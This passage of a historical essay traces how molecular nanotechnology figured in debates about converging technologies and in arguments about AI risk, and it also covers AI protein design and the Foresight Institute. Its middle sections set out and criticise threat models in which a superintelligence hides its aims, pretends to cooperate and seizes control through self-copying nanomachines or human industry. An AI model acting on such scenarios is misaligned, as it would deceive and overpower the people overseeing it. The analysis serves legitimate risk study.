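The European Commission asked its own expert group for a response, with the philosopher Alfred Nordmann of the Technical University of Darmstadt as rapporteur. The group's 2004 report, *Converging Technologies: Shaping the Future of European Societies*, objected to letting the technologies set the direction. It defined converging technologies as ones that help each other towards a common goal, and the group wanted society to choose that goal first. A programme might begin with obesity, for example, and bring in whichever sciences could help, including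 social science. The group preferred engineering *for* the mind and body, such as glasses for weak eyes, to engineering *of* the mind and body.

The ETC Group, a Canadian-based organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified crops, agreed that the technologies were converging but saw the convergence as the problem. In 2003 it replaced the acronym NBIC with BANG, for bits, atoms, neurons and genes, and warned that a few companies could come to control the building blocks of life and industry. Munshi and colleagues note that environmental activists tended to reuse arguments they had long made about biotechnology. The concern about ownership applies with or without assemblers, because a company can patent a nanoparticle as easily as a gene.

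| Grouping | Proposed by | What joins the technologies | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNR | Kurzweil and Joy | Self-replication and rapid improvement | Limited controls (Kurzweil) or relinquishment (Joy) |
| NBIC | Roco and Bainbridge, 2002 | Shared scale and instruments | Joint research to improve human abilities |
| Converging technologies | European expert group, 2004 | A goal that society has chosen | Public debate about goals before research |
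| BANG | ETC Group, 2003 | Corporate control of basic building blocks | A halt until governments have rules |

Each author grouped the technologies for a purpose, and comparing the four versions makes it hard to believe that the technologies naturally form a single group. The NBIC version treated computers mainly as tools for people, so it gave little attention to the intelligent machines with their own goals that had frightened Joy. The Foresight Institute adopted some of the new vocabulary anyway, and called its November 2008 weekend meeting "Convergence08".

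### Nordmann's "if and then"

Three years after the European report, Nordmann turned to the way people argued about such futures. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, describes a pattern of reasoning that runs roughly like this:

1. If a certain technology became possible, it would raise a serious ethical problem.
2. Nothing in the laws of nature forbids the technology, or some trend seems to lead towards it.
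3. People must therefore deal with the ethical problem now.

The "if" in the first step has disappeared by the third. In one of Nordmann's examples, the first step is that if doctors could make people immortal, withholding the treatment might amount to murder. From this, some enthusiasts conclude that anyone who questions immortality research today is complicit in killing people. Another example is the claim that society must prepare for global abundance because molecular manufacturing might arrive within 20 to 50 years.

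Nordmann distinguished what is physically possible, which breaks no law of nature, from what is technically possible, which people can build. The distinction applies directly to Drexler, whose calculations were about physical possibility. Nordmann also thought that ethical concern is scarce, and that people who devote it to incredible futures neglect the present. His examples of present concerns were brain implants that already change patients' moods, radio tags that track objects, and new materials, which might matter as much as plastics had.

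His best illustration of a misused trend comes from a workshop on links between brains and computers. Paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, in 2006. The workshop's draft minutes suggested that similar progress might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020, but two measurements were not enough to predict a date. If the speed rose by the same amount each year, patients would have sent about 22 letters a minute in 2020. If it multiplied twentyfold every four years, they would have matched ordinary speech, at roughly 750 letters a minute, by about 2013. The workshop was right that speeds would rise, and in 2023 an implant let a paralysed woman produce 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation.

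### Whether unlikely dangers deserve early attention

Other philosophers replied that a small chance of an enormous harm can deserve more attention than a certain but limited one. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a technology will kill a billion people, and a year's work now would cut that chance by a thousandth of its size. The work would save 10,000 lives on average. If the same effort would save 2,500 lives when spent on a present danger, the speculative work is the better choice. These numbers are invented, and different ones can reverse the conclusion. If the chance of disaster is 0.1 percent, the speculative work saves only 1,000 lives on average and is the worse choice. If the technology is so remote that early work teaches people nothing useful, the work saves nobody.

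The reply is stronger because a new technology is easiest to steer before companies and armies depend on it, which is also when people know least about it. Ethicists who wait for certainty may be too late to change much. The total amount of ethical concern also isn't fixed, since someone who enjoys thinking about replicators might not otherwise study the safety of sunscreen.

*Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* makes a similar case from the history of environmental ethics, suggesting that speculation can bring out values and questions that people would otherwise miss. The German philosopher Armin Grunwald took a middle position. He accepted speculation about future technologies if its authors made clear how much they knew, but he did not want it called applied ethics, because it cannot yet guide decisions.

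Nordmann criticised Bostrom for arguing in 2006 that it was important to consider the possibility of human-level AI by 2050 because nobody could rule it out. Nordmann was right about the logic, because the same argument would justify preparing for almost anything. But AI did deserve early thought, and the people who gave it some had a head start when capable systems appeared. Many of them had thought assemblers were closer than AI, but assemblers have not been built.

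Nordmann's remedy was to take a vision seriously when it guides research that someone is already funding. In 2007, universities and companies around the world were working on machine learning, while hardly anyone was trying to build an assembler. By that standard, AI had a stronger claim to be taken seriously than the assembler did, although Nordmann did not draw this conclusion.

### Visioneers and science fiction

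Historians instead asked why such visions attract support even though they so often disappoint. In *The Visioneers* (2012), W. Patrick McCray used the title word for people who combine a grand vision of the future with detailed engineering. His main examples are Gerard O'Neill and Drexler. Both did calculations and published designs, but they also recruited followers, courted the press and looked for patrons. This explains why Drexler's work is hard to classify. His readers saw him as an engineer because of his equations, but scientists considered him a publicist because he lacked experiments.

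In his earlier article McCray argued that we can learn more from predictions like Drexler's about the time when people made them than about the future. The 1992 testimony fits this well. It promised clean industry to senators who had just been discussing the environment and were worried about foreign competition. Supporters of the NNI later made similar promises about jobs and health, and forecast a trillion-dollar market by 2015. The futurists were therefore not alone in making extravagant promises, though the NNI's supporters attached theirs to research that laboratories could already do.

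In *Nanovision* (2008), Colin Milburn, a scholar of literature and science, argued that nobody can cleanly separate nanotechnology from science fiction, because both describe machines that do not exist as if they were nearly real. Feynman's talk has a fictional forerunner in Robert Heinlein's story *Waldo* (1942), in which an inventor uses mechanical hands to build smaller hands, and continues until he can operate on single nerve cells. In Milburn's view, scientists who dismissed Drexler as a fiction writer were trying to keep science separate from fiction, although their own brochures mixed the two.

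A design that originated in fiction can still be sound. Engineers who handle radioactive material, for example, use remote-controlled hands that they call waldoes, after Heinlein's story. Milburn's account helps explain why the idea spread and why it embarrassed scientists, but it cannot establish whether a carbon atom will bond where the designer wants it.

### Why the field stayed small

Luke Muehlhauser, who had earlier run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at nanotechnology for practical lessons. The funder he worked for was trying to help the young field of AI safety to grow. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), he compared molecular nanotechnology with cryonics, another field that had stayed tiny for decades, and found three things they had in common:

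- Advocates wrote for the public before they had done much technical work. Established scientists resented the attention and sometimes wrongly believed that a lot of money had come with it.
- The advocates were dismissive of the neighbouring sciences, chemistry in one case and the study of frozen tissue in the other. Those were the fields from which they most needed recruits.
- The neighbouring scientists responded by keeping them out.

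Drexler's record fits the first point only loosely. He published a scientific paper five years before *Engines of Creation*, but his technical book came six years after it, when many chemists had already made up their minds. Muehlhauser's most detailed evidence for the third point concerns cryonics. By one advocate's account, specialists in freezing tissue changed their society's rules to stop people involved in cryonics from joining, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. The closest case he describes in nanotechnology, the lobbying over the 2003 study, was less organised.

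Muehlhauser was unsure that any of this mattered, and allowed that doubts about whether the technology could work might entirely explain the slow growth. That explanation is more convincing, because even a crude working assembler would have brought in chemists whatever they thought of Drexler. Tactless advocates can delay a field, and more tact might have won Drexler a few more experiments and a fairer hearing in 2003.

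### The charge that the outlook is an ideology

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attacked the futurists' whole outlook. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and a dream of a technological utopia, and that they descend from twentieth-century eugenics, which aimed to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. In their view, companies are now pursuing this utopia by trying to build artificial general intelligence, a system meant to do almost anything. They say that nobody can test such a system properly because nobody can specify what it is for, and that poor and marginalised people are harmed. They prefer small systems built for defined tasks.

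Many of the same people did move between the Extropians, the Foresight Institute and the Singularity Institute. Good's idea of breeding geniuses is a clear example of the link with eugenics. The link is weaker for the Extropians, who wanted individuals to choose changes to their own bodies and distrusted governments that might force such changes on anyone. Critics answer that competition can pressure people into them even when no government does.

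James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had replied to an earlier form of the charge in 2023. They compared it to a conspiracy theory and complained that it left out the socialists and feminists who had hoped for the same technologies. The writer Ozy Brennan objected in 2024 that the label hides large disagreements between the movements. Disagreements among the early writers support this objection. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for years about whether AI would take off suddenly, and Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop the research that the bundle supposedly drives.

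Showing where a belief came from also does not show that it is false. People who hope to live for ever have a motive to believe in cell repair machines, which is a reason to check their calculations carefully before accepting or rejecting them.

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker describes a faith in technological salvation that treats every problem as technical, promises endless growth and offers an escape from death. He thinks it appeals to billionaires because it makes their companies seem essential to human survival. He also argues that much of the promised technology will not work, a claim that events can test. No one has built a molecular assembler in forty years, which supports the sceptics of molecular nanotechnology. But Becker's doubts about superhuman AI already look much weaker, since AI systems now do original research.

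## Nanotechnology in later arguments that AI could take control, 2006 to 2026

Drexler treated assemblers and AI as technologies that would speed each other's development and that were each dangerous on their own. From 2006, writers on AI risk used molecular nanotechnology mainly to explain how a computer program could act in the physical world without human help.

### From a rival danger to an AI's tool

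In August 2006 Yudkowsky (2006) circulated a draft of "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", which Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) later published in their collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Six years before the draft, he had wanted to finish an AI before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology. He still wanted AI to come first, but nanotechnology now mattered largely because an AI might invent it. He wrote that AI did not belong on the same graph as progress in medicine or manufacturing because an AI, unlike even a very tall skyscraper, could start doing its own engineering.

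Yudkowsky expected a mind much faster than a human one to look for "rapid infrastructure", tools that work at its own speed. Molecular nanotechnology seemed suitable to him because its basic operations are fast and atoms are a ready supply of identical parts for machines that copy themselves. He guessed that an AI might get such tools in about a week, which is about 19,000 years of thinking at a millionfold speed-up. He wrote that the details were only his imaginings and that an AI that found one path blocked would choose another.

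Yudkowsky also used nanotechnology as a safety margin. Just as engineers design a bridge to carry more than they expect to drive over it, he wanted AI designers to assume that their system would have absolute power. If the system would hurt people with that power, its goals are wrong, whatever it can really do. This test is useful even if assemblers are impossible, but a prediction that an AI will use them needs much more evidence.

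Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) put the idea into a longer story in which an AI improves itself, prepares in secret while pretending to cooperate, and acts openly only when nobody can stop it. Bostrom retold Yudkowsky's scenario as one illustration of the secret stage, and expected a real superintelligence to think of something better. He also allowed that it might win without nanotechnology, by manipulating politics and markets or by taking over existing weapons, but he thought this might be needlessly slow compared with building its own infrastructure from machines that work at molecular speed.

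### The premises

Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known form in June 2022, in a list of 43 reasons to expect disaster that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hosts as *AGI Ruin*. The second item holds that a sufficiently intelligent system with a moderately good connection to the world could soon do without human infrastructure. Nanotechnology was his usual example because Drexler and others had worked out what looked like a minimum for what it could do. The reasoning has four premises:

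1. A superhuman AI can design molecular machines mostly by thinking.
2. Existing laboratories can make the first crude machines for a customer they know only through the internet.
3. Those machines can build better ones, until the AI has factories, power and computers that need no people.
4. All of this happens too fast for anyone to respond.

The second premise has the most support, since companies already make biological molecules to order. The third repeats Drexler's old route from proteins to stiffer machines, including the transition from wet to dry machinery that Jones could not see how to achieve.

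Yudkowsky also used nanotechnology in the list to mark the level of ability at which a mistake becomes fatal. Engineers usually learn from failures, but he argued that a failure with an AI able to build nanomachines would leave nobody alive to try again. Its developers also could not train it by letting it fail to build them a million times, so both its skill and its good behaviour would have to carry over from safer tasks. In his example of a rescue, an AI uses nanomachines to destroy every graphics processor in the world so that nobody can build a hostile AI. He said he did not advocate this, and meant it as a rough measure of how powerful a protective AI would have to be.

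In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* defends the physical side of the argument at length. They note that algae are already solar-powered factories, about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, that copy themselves in less than a day. They also argue that engineers could improve on life. Evolution is slow. By their formula, a mutation that raises reproduction by 3 percent needs about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Evolution also has to proceed in small useful steps, as Drexler had argued in 1981. That may be why, by their count, life has evolved a freely rotating wheel only three times, always at the molecular scale. As an example of what a designer might do, they cite Freitas's 1998 plan for an artificial red blood cell, a tiny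 pressure vessel that would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural cell of the same volume.

These examples are good evidence that biology has not reached the limits of physics, but much weaker evidence of what the first superhuman AI could build, as the supplement acknowledges. Its best guess is that the remaining problem is "mostly like a cognitive challenge". Most of the later argument has been about that guess.

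### The investigation of "diamondoid bacteria"

In the 2022 list, Yudkowsky called the AI's microscopic weapons "diamondoid bacteria". The pseudonymous forum writer titotal (2023), a computational physicist who simulates materials at the nanoscale, examined the phrase in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*. In September 2023, titotal traced it to a Twitter post Yudkowsky had made two years earlier and found no scientific paper that used it. Chemists use "diamondoid" for a family of small cage-shaped hydrocarbons, while supporters of molecular nanotechnology use it for almost any stiff, strongly bonded material.

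The closest real research was the Nanofactory Collaboration's attempt to build diamond by mechanosynthesis. It planned to have a working, large-scale assembly process by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030. According to titotal, all its listed publications were theoretical or computational.

One of them simulated a tool meant to carry a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface and leave them there. The pair readily bonded to the surface, but when the tool pulled away it usually lifted the carbon back up, because that took less energy than leaving it behind. A tool tipped with germanium failed in four runs out of five, and one tipped with silicon failed every time. Two such tools would also fuse together if they touched, a serious defect in a factory meant to hold enormous numbers of them. A later paper reported that the germanium tool worked every time in a more advanced simulation.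 titotal found this hard to believe, while a commenter suggested that the first method had neglected the vibration of the atoms. Only an experiment could show which simulation was right about this single step.

Moriarty's group never got that far. He told titotal that it had abandoned diamond after ten months because the surface was so hard to image. Apparently only one group had ever imaged it, and without an image nobody can tell whether an atom has landed in the right place. The calculations about tools did not cover microscopes, so they did not predict this problem.

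At the current rate of research, titotal guessed, nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all.

The investigation seriously weakens the idea that human researchers were close to building such machines. But Yudkowsky's argument concerns a superintelligence, and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the question was what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. Kokotajlo put the chance of some very powerful nanofactory-like machine at about 50 percent, but the chance that it would consist of diamondoid at only 5 percent. titotal thought a diamondoid factory had at most a 10 percent chance of being possible even in principle. Both put the chance that physics allows some self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria above 90 percent, though titotal had no idea how much more impressive it could be. Kokotajlo admitted making up the 50 percent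 figure and suspected the same of titotal's. Their numbers are useful mainly for showing that they disagreed over how soon a superintelligence could build such a machine and how far it would surpass life.

Yudkowsky agreed with most of Kokotajlo's reply and said he now preferred "covalently bonded" to "diamondoid". That wording led to another dispute, in *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents* (2023). Yudkowsky had described flesh as held together by static cling, because weak forces fold proteins into shape. He argued that machines with strong bonds throughout could easily tear cells apart. titotal objected that the backbone of every protein also has strong bonds, and that enzymes work because they are flexible. A physicist in the discussion estimated that the best carbon composites would outperform the toughest biological materials by less than a factor of ten, far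 less than the difference between strong and weak bonds suggests. Ordinary diamond is also brittle and cracks more easily than bone. The comparison of bonds exaggerates the advantage of stronger machines, though they might still be very dangerous.

### Whether thought can replace experiments

Drexler's fast experiments required assemblers, so an AI trying to make the first assembler would have only ordinary laboratories. According to titotal, the AI would have to either work at the pace of human laboratory workers or wait for people to build it an automated laboratory. Laboratory workers have to order parts, prepare samples and find out what went wrong in the previous experiment.

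Simulation can replace only some of this work. Nobody can exactly solve the equations for the electrons in a large group of atoms, so chemists use approximations, and the better ones can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. One commenter noted that a patient AI could wait that long. Another suggested that an AI might need nanocomputers for the calculations needed to invent nanotechnology. If so, Drexler's loop would be hard to start, because each technology would require the other first.

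In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another part of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments cause some delay but argue that a good thinker can shorten it by finding answers in old data, choosing faster tests, running many unreliable tests at once, or building a device that works whichever theory is true. They point out that Einstein's general relativity already explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, so careful physicists did not have to wait for the 1919 eclipse to believe it. They also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early because researchers kept improving the slowest parts of the work.

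The examples support a more modest conclusion than a takeover within weeks. The genome project still took 13 years. Einstein needed one compact theory and had accurate measurements to compare it with, while the builder of a molecular machine must deal with contamination and defects that existing data may not cover.

The time an AI would need to develop an assembler depends heavily on how many experiments must be done one after another. A very fast AI could finish a project that needs five one-day tests in a week, but one that needs 500, each depending on the last, would take well over a year however clever the AI is. Nobody knows how many an assembler would require. The history of mechanosynthesis suggests that people would need many, though a superintelligence would surely need fewer.

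Parts of titotal's case are out of date. In 2023 AI helped titotal mainly with coding and paperwork, and titotal's main estimate covered about a decade and assumed no intelligence explosion. AI systems now do original research, so a lack of ideas is less likely to hold a project back, but faster thinking alone does not make a surface easier to image.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes that researchers make such disputes more precise by defining one technology concretely, stating how many AI workers there are and what equipment they control, and estimating how long the work would take. For nanotechnology, researchers would list the experiments and how long each would take, instead of arguing in general terms about intelligence.

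### What remains if assemblers are impossible

The most common reply to titotal was that nanotechnology is only an example. Yudkowsky and Soares write that their guess about it "isn't critical" to the book, and they deliberately wrote the story in its second part so that an AI takes control without any general ability to build things atom by atom. Molecular machines appear at the end of the story, when the superintelligence pushes its technology towards the limits of physics. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* calls the exact technologies speculative.

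Commenters disagreed about whether it should matter that an example had failed. One compared Yudkowsky to a passenger who insists that a ship's boilers will explode and, when an engineer shows that they are sound, says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The passenger might be right, this commenter argued, but listeners should be a little less worried than before. Another replied that the warning was about a saboteur on board, and the boilers were just one thing he might use.

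Ruling out assemblers would lower the estimated chance that a hostile superintelligence could take control, but how much depends on its other routes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 60 percent chance of being able to win with molecular nanotechnology and, independently, a 50 percent chance of being able to win some other way. Its total chance is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80 percent, which falls to 50 percent if assemblers are impossible. If the other routes have a 90 percent chance, the total falls only from 96 to 90 percent. Whether assemblers are possible doesn't affect whether the AI would be hostile.

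A broader reply is that people cannot list what a much greater intelligence would think of. An essay read on the SSC Podcast (2025) describes a chimpanzee that feels safe in a tree because it cannot imagine ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. The comparison is a good reason not to call something impossible just because nobody knows how to do it. But it is not evidence that any particular technology is possible, since the chimpanzee could not guess what people are still unable to do either.

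Any substitute for nanotechnology in these arguments has to include a way for the AI to keep its computers running after it takes control. When a commenter suggested using pandemics as the example instead, Yudkowsky replied that an AI has no reason to kill the people who keep its computers running until it has its own manufacturing. Others answered that it could wait for people to build robots and power supplies, or keep some human workers. *The industrial explosion* describes how such industry might grow. AI would direct human labour first, and robots would take over later, probably before anyone has nanotechnology. The table lists the different versions of the argument.

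| Version | What it requires | If assemblers are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden AI strikes suddenly | Tiny self-copying machines that soon replace human industry | Fails, unless engineered organisms could do the same job |
| An AI waits for automation | Robots, chip factories and power stations that run without people | Survives, but probably takes years |
| An AI rules through people | Persuasion, money, hacking or control of weapons | Survives |
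| People use AI to seize power | Obedient AI in the hands of a small group | Survives |

The last version does not require a hostile AI, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists AI-enabled autocracies among its main concerns. Turchin and Denkenberger similarly argue in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that different catastrophes dominate at different levels of AI ability.

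Without assemblers, most of the case for AI danger remains, but the fastest and most certain disaster becomes much less likely. If an AI depended on human industry for years, people might get warnings and several chances to correct its goals. A small project would also be less able to overpower everyone else. That weakens Yudkowsky's claim that the first serious failure must be the last, though a slow loss of control could still be permanent.

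The extra time helps only if people notice the danger and can still act. Companies have good commercial reasons to automate factories and laboratories, so people may build the infrastructure that a hostile AI would otherwise have to invent. Each step would also reduce the AI's need for human workers. Drexler thought in 1986 that rulers' need for workers had protected people from them.

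## AI arrives first: molecular design, Foresight and the old forecasts, 2010 to 2026

Capable AI arrived without assemblers. One of the first sciences it changed was protein engineering, Drexler's starting point in 1981. AI programs now design new proteins that work in the laboratory, but nobody has yet used those proteins to build anything like an assembler.

### How AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape

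Predicting how natural proteins fold, the problem Drexler had set aside in 1981, stayed hard for decades, and a laboratory could spend months or years working out a single structure with X-rays. In 2020 AlphaFold, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, largely solved the problem for single proteins. It works roughly like this:

1. The program searches databases for related proteins from other species and lines up their sequences of amino acids.
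2. It looks for positions that change together. If a mutation at one position usually comes with a mutation at another, the two probably touch in the folded protein.
3. A neural network estimates how every pair of positions is arranged and revises the estimates until they are consistent. If A is next to B and B is next to C, for example, A cannot be far from C.
4. The network turns these estimates into coordinates, feeds the result back through itself a few times, and reports how confident it is about each part.

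In a blind contest that year, AlphaFold's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about 0.1 nanometres, less than the length of a carbon bond. The next-best entry's error was nearly three times as large.

AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had measured over roughly fifty years of slow laboratory work. It is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, and it predicts a static structure although proteins move.

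### Designing new proteins

David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington showed in 2003 that a computer could design a protein with a shape not known in nature. The program calculated the energy of many possible arrangements and looked for one with low energy. The Foresight Institute gave Baker one of its Feynman Prizes in 2004. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, two of AlphaFold's developers.

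In 2023 Baker's group published RFdiffusion, which works like an image generator. The group added random noise to known protein structures and trained a network to remove it. Given pure noise and a requirement, such as fitting against one patch of a virus protein, the network produces a new protein backbone. A second network chooses amino acids for it. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold then predicts the shape of the proposed sequence, and the researchers discard any design whose predicted shape differs from the intended one. They order DNA encoding the remaining designs, and bacteria use it to make the proteins.

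Most of the published success rates are for binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. In 2022 Baker's group had to test tens of thousands of designs for each target, and usually far fewer than 1 percent worked. With RFdiffusion the group tested 95 designs for each of five targets, and 19 percent bound. BindCraft, which an international team published in 2025, adjusts a sequence until AlphaFold predicts a good fit. Its success rate averaged 46 percent over 12 targets and ranged from 10 to 100 percent.

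If one design in a thousand works, a laboratory has to test about 2,300 for a 90 percent chance of at least one success. With a success rate of 19 percent it has to test 11, and with 46 percent only 4. A small laboratory can therefore do in a few weeks what used to require a large screening facility.

That calculation assumes that designs succeed or fail independently, and they do not. Chai Discovery reported in 2025 that its Chai-2 model had designed antibodies for 52 targets, with up to 20 attempts at each and a success rate of about 16 percent. If the attempts were independent, 20 would produce at least one success for 97 percent of targets. Chai-2 succeeded for only half, so some targets are much harder than others, and more attempts may not help with those.

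Binding is also the easiest function to design, since the protein only has to stick to its target. An enzyme has to hold another molecule and change it. In 2025 Baker's group reported designed enzymes that cut a chemical bond in several steps and whose structures matched the designs to within 0.1 nanometres. The best were about as efficient as an average natural enzyme, though the group tested them on a molecule that is unusually easy to cut.

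### How far this goes along Drexler's path

The table compares the steps of the path Drexler proposed in 1981 with what laboratories have done.

| Step | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Design proteins that fold as planned | Routine for many small proteins |
| Design proteins that hold a molecule and change it | Done for a few reactions |
| Join moving parts into a programmable machine | Hinges, axles and rotors exist, but no such machine |
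| Use protein machines to build stiffer ones | Nobody has done it |

Baker's laboratory published its axles and rotors in 2022. Random motion moves the rotor among several positions on its axle, and no motor drives it.

Researchers designed both alpha-4 and Baker's 2003 protein without first solving the problem of predicting protein structures. Drexler had set that problem aside, but it turned out to be worth solving first, because design became easy only once researchers could use AlphaFold to reject most bad designs before making them.

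In January 2015, Drexler told Open Philanthropy that soft machines made of folded molecules, at one end of his path, are difficult to design but easy for laboratories to make, while hard machines made of materials like diamond, at the other end, are simple to design but nobody can make them. AI has mostly made soft machines easier to design. It has done much less to make hard machines easier to build, and the argument for assemblers depends on hard machines.

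He also listed work that people could do in advance: a programming language for nanofactories, calculations of how guided molecules react, a catalogue of parts, and designs for products such as solar cells. This was the design-ahead idea from *Engines of Creation*, nearly thirty years later. AI systems in 2026 are good at writing software and doing calculations, so a small team could now produce much more of this material than Drexler could in 2015, although the team would still have no way to test most of the parts.

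### Automated engineering in 2026

AI systems now do some of the work Drexler meant by automated engineering, and they do best where the problem is well defined. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. It got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. If each problem were a full day's work, a working year of about 250 problems would cost under $750. That is far more than the dollar or so for which Drexler's block of sapphire was supposed to do an engineer's year of work, but less than a hundredth of an expert's salary.

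Large software projects have also become much faster. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described moving about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising the AI. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, rebuilt one of its systems as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). The engineer in charge estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two, which makes the project three to seven times faster, an enormous gain for a business but far short of a factor of a million.

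Rewriting a program suits AI because the old version shows what the new one should do. EURISKO could similarly test its designs in a battle simulator, but much engineering has no such check.

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On one task, the analysis of a data centre, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

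They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Automated engineering as Drexler described it depends on good selection, so a system that generates good proposals but judges them badly needs an outside test or a person to choose among them.

In 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its A-Lab, where AI-directed robots mix and heat powders, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists reanalysed the measurements and concluded that it had made no new materials. The robots worked quickly, but people had to check the results because the software that interpreted them was not reliable enough.

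### Drexler's later views on AI

By 2015, Drexler was describing cheaper computing as the main link from nanotechnology to AI. He told Open Philanthropy that nanofactories could make arrays of billions of tiny processors and cut the power needed for a given amount of computing by a factor of roughly a million. At that rate, the work of a gigawatt data centre would take a kilowatt. AI chips have since become perhaps a hundred times more efficient at the simple arithmetic that neural networks use, so the remaining gain would be smaller.

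Drexler no longer thought the two technologies needed the same kind of safety research. He thought the danger from nanofactories was deliberate misuse rather than accidents. He noted that AI had a technical research agenda for safety and that atomically precise manufacturing had none. The people he was talking to included Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and later the head of Anthropic.

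Drexler's main work on AI is *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a long report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It argues against picturing superintelligence as one machine that rewrites itself and pursues its own goals. Drexler started from how people develop AI, which involves choosing a network design, collecting data, and training and testing the network. Separate programs could take over each of these tasks, so AI would speed up its own development without any one program improving itself. The result would be a large set of services, each doing a limited job with a limited budget, and some of them would create new services.

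He argued that people could therefore have superhuman help with any task without building an agent that has long-term aims. For example, one system could propose several plans for a new city, others could look for flaws, and people would choose. The idea resembles his 1986 proposal that AI systems should check one another. He did not claim that services would be safe in every case, since people could misuse them or build dangerous agents anyway.

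The AI researcher Richard Ngo and others objected that agents would win in competition. Suppose a project has 100 steps that each take an AI one minute. An agent working without approvals finishes in 100 minutes. If a person spends ten minutes approving each step, the project takes 1,100 minutes, and a company whose rivals skip the approvals will be tempted to skip them too.

The record supports parts of both views. Developers have found that one large general model does most jobs better than many narrow ones, and they sell such models as agents that work for hours without approval. This is closer to what the critics expected. But AI has so far sped up AI research much as Drexler described. Many copies and tools do separate tasks inside companies where people still decide what to build, and no single program has redesigned itself independently.

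In *AI Prospects*, a series of essays he began publishing online in 2024, Drexler continues to treat intelligence as a resource that people can organise rather than a creature with a will of its own. He also argues that AI for protein design has removed an obstacle to advanced nanotechnology. The success rates for new proteins support that claim for the early steps.

### The Foresight Institute turns to AI

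Drexler's old institute moved towards ordinary nanoscale science before it moved towards AI. It renamed itself the Foresight Nanotech Institute in May 2005, and from then until 2008 it published a weekly digest on how such science could help with clean water, energy and health. It took its old name back in June 2009.

In early 2010 the Foresight Institute held a conference on the synergy of molecular manufacturing and artificial general intelligence, giving AI as much prominence as nanotechnology, which it had not had in 1989. According to the institute, J. Storrs Hall, then its president, said on that occasion that the 1989 vision had rested on building at the atomic scale and on machines that could make more machines, and that the reality was "shaping up differently".

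Foresight's next meetings on AI treated AI as a tool. A workshop in September 2016 covered AI for scientific progress, and one in May 2017 covered AI for atomic precision. The institute was very small then, but tax filings in ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute* show that it grew quickly afterwards.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $137,000 | $131,000 |
| 2015 | $173,000 | $256,000 |
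| 2020 | $502,000 | $403,000 |
| 2022 | $2.4 million | $2.0 million |
| 2023 | $3.6 million | $2.6 million |
| 2024 | $9.4 million | $3.7 million |

The last jump in revenue may not reflect a lasting trend. Siviq's *The Foresight Institute*, which breaks down the 2024 filing, lists one non-cash contribution of almost $4.5 million, nearly half of that year's revenue.

The institute paid out about $1.47 million in grants in 2024. American organisations received $779,000, about a third of which went to three groups that work on AI safety or on preparing for advanced AI: FAR AI, Convergence Analysis and MATS Research. The filing lists these payments only as research grants and does not name the foreign recipients, who received another $596,000, so the amount that went to nanotechnology cannot be determined from it. The institute also ran a workshop on molecular machines that year and continued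 to award the Feynman Prizes.

In its *Guidelines and Policies* (2025), Foresight Institute offered $4.5 to $5.5 million a year in grants, with some above $300,000. In 2026 it opened AI Nodes in San Francisco and Berlin, which give researchers money, desks and computers. *We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin* presents them as a response to the concentration of computing power, talent and decisions in a few places.

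In the first half of 2026, Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offered around $3 million a year in grants across seven areas, with molecular nanotechnology listed last. The institute did not require projects in nanotechnology and longevity to reduce the risks from AI, but it said they would get smaller grants than projects in AI safety.

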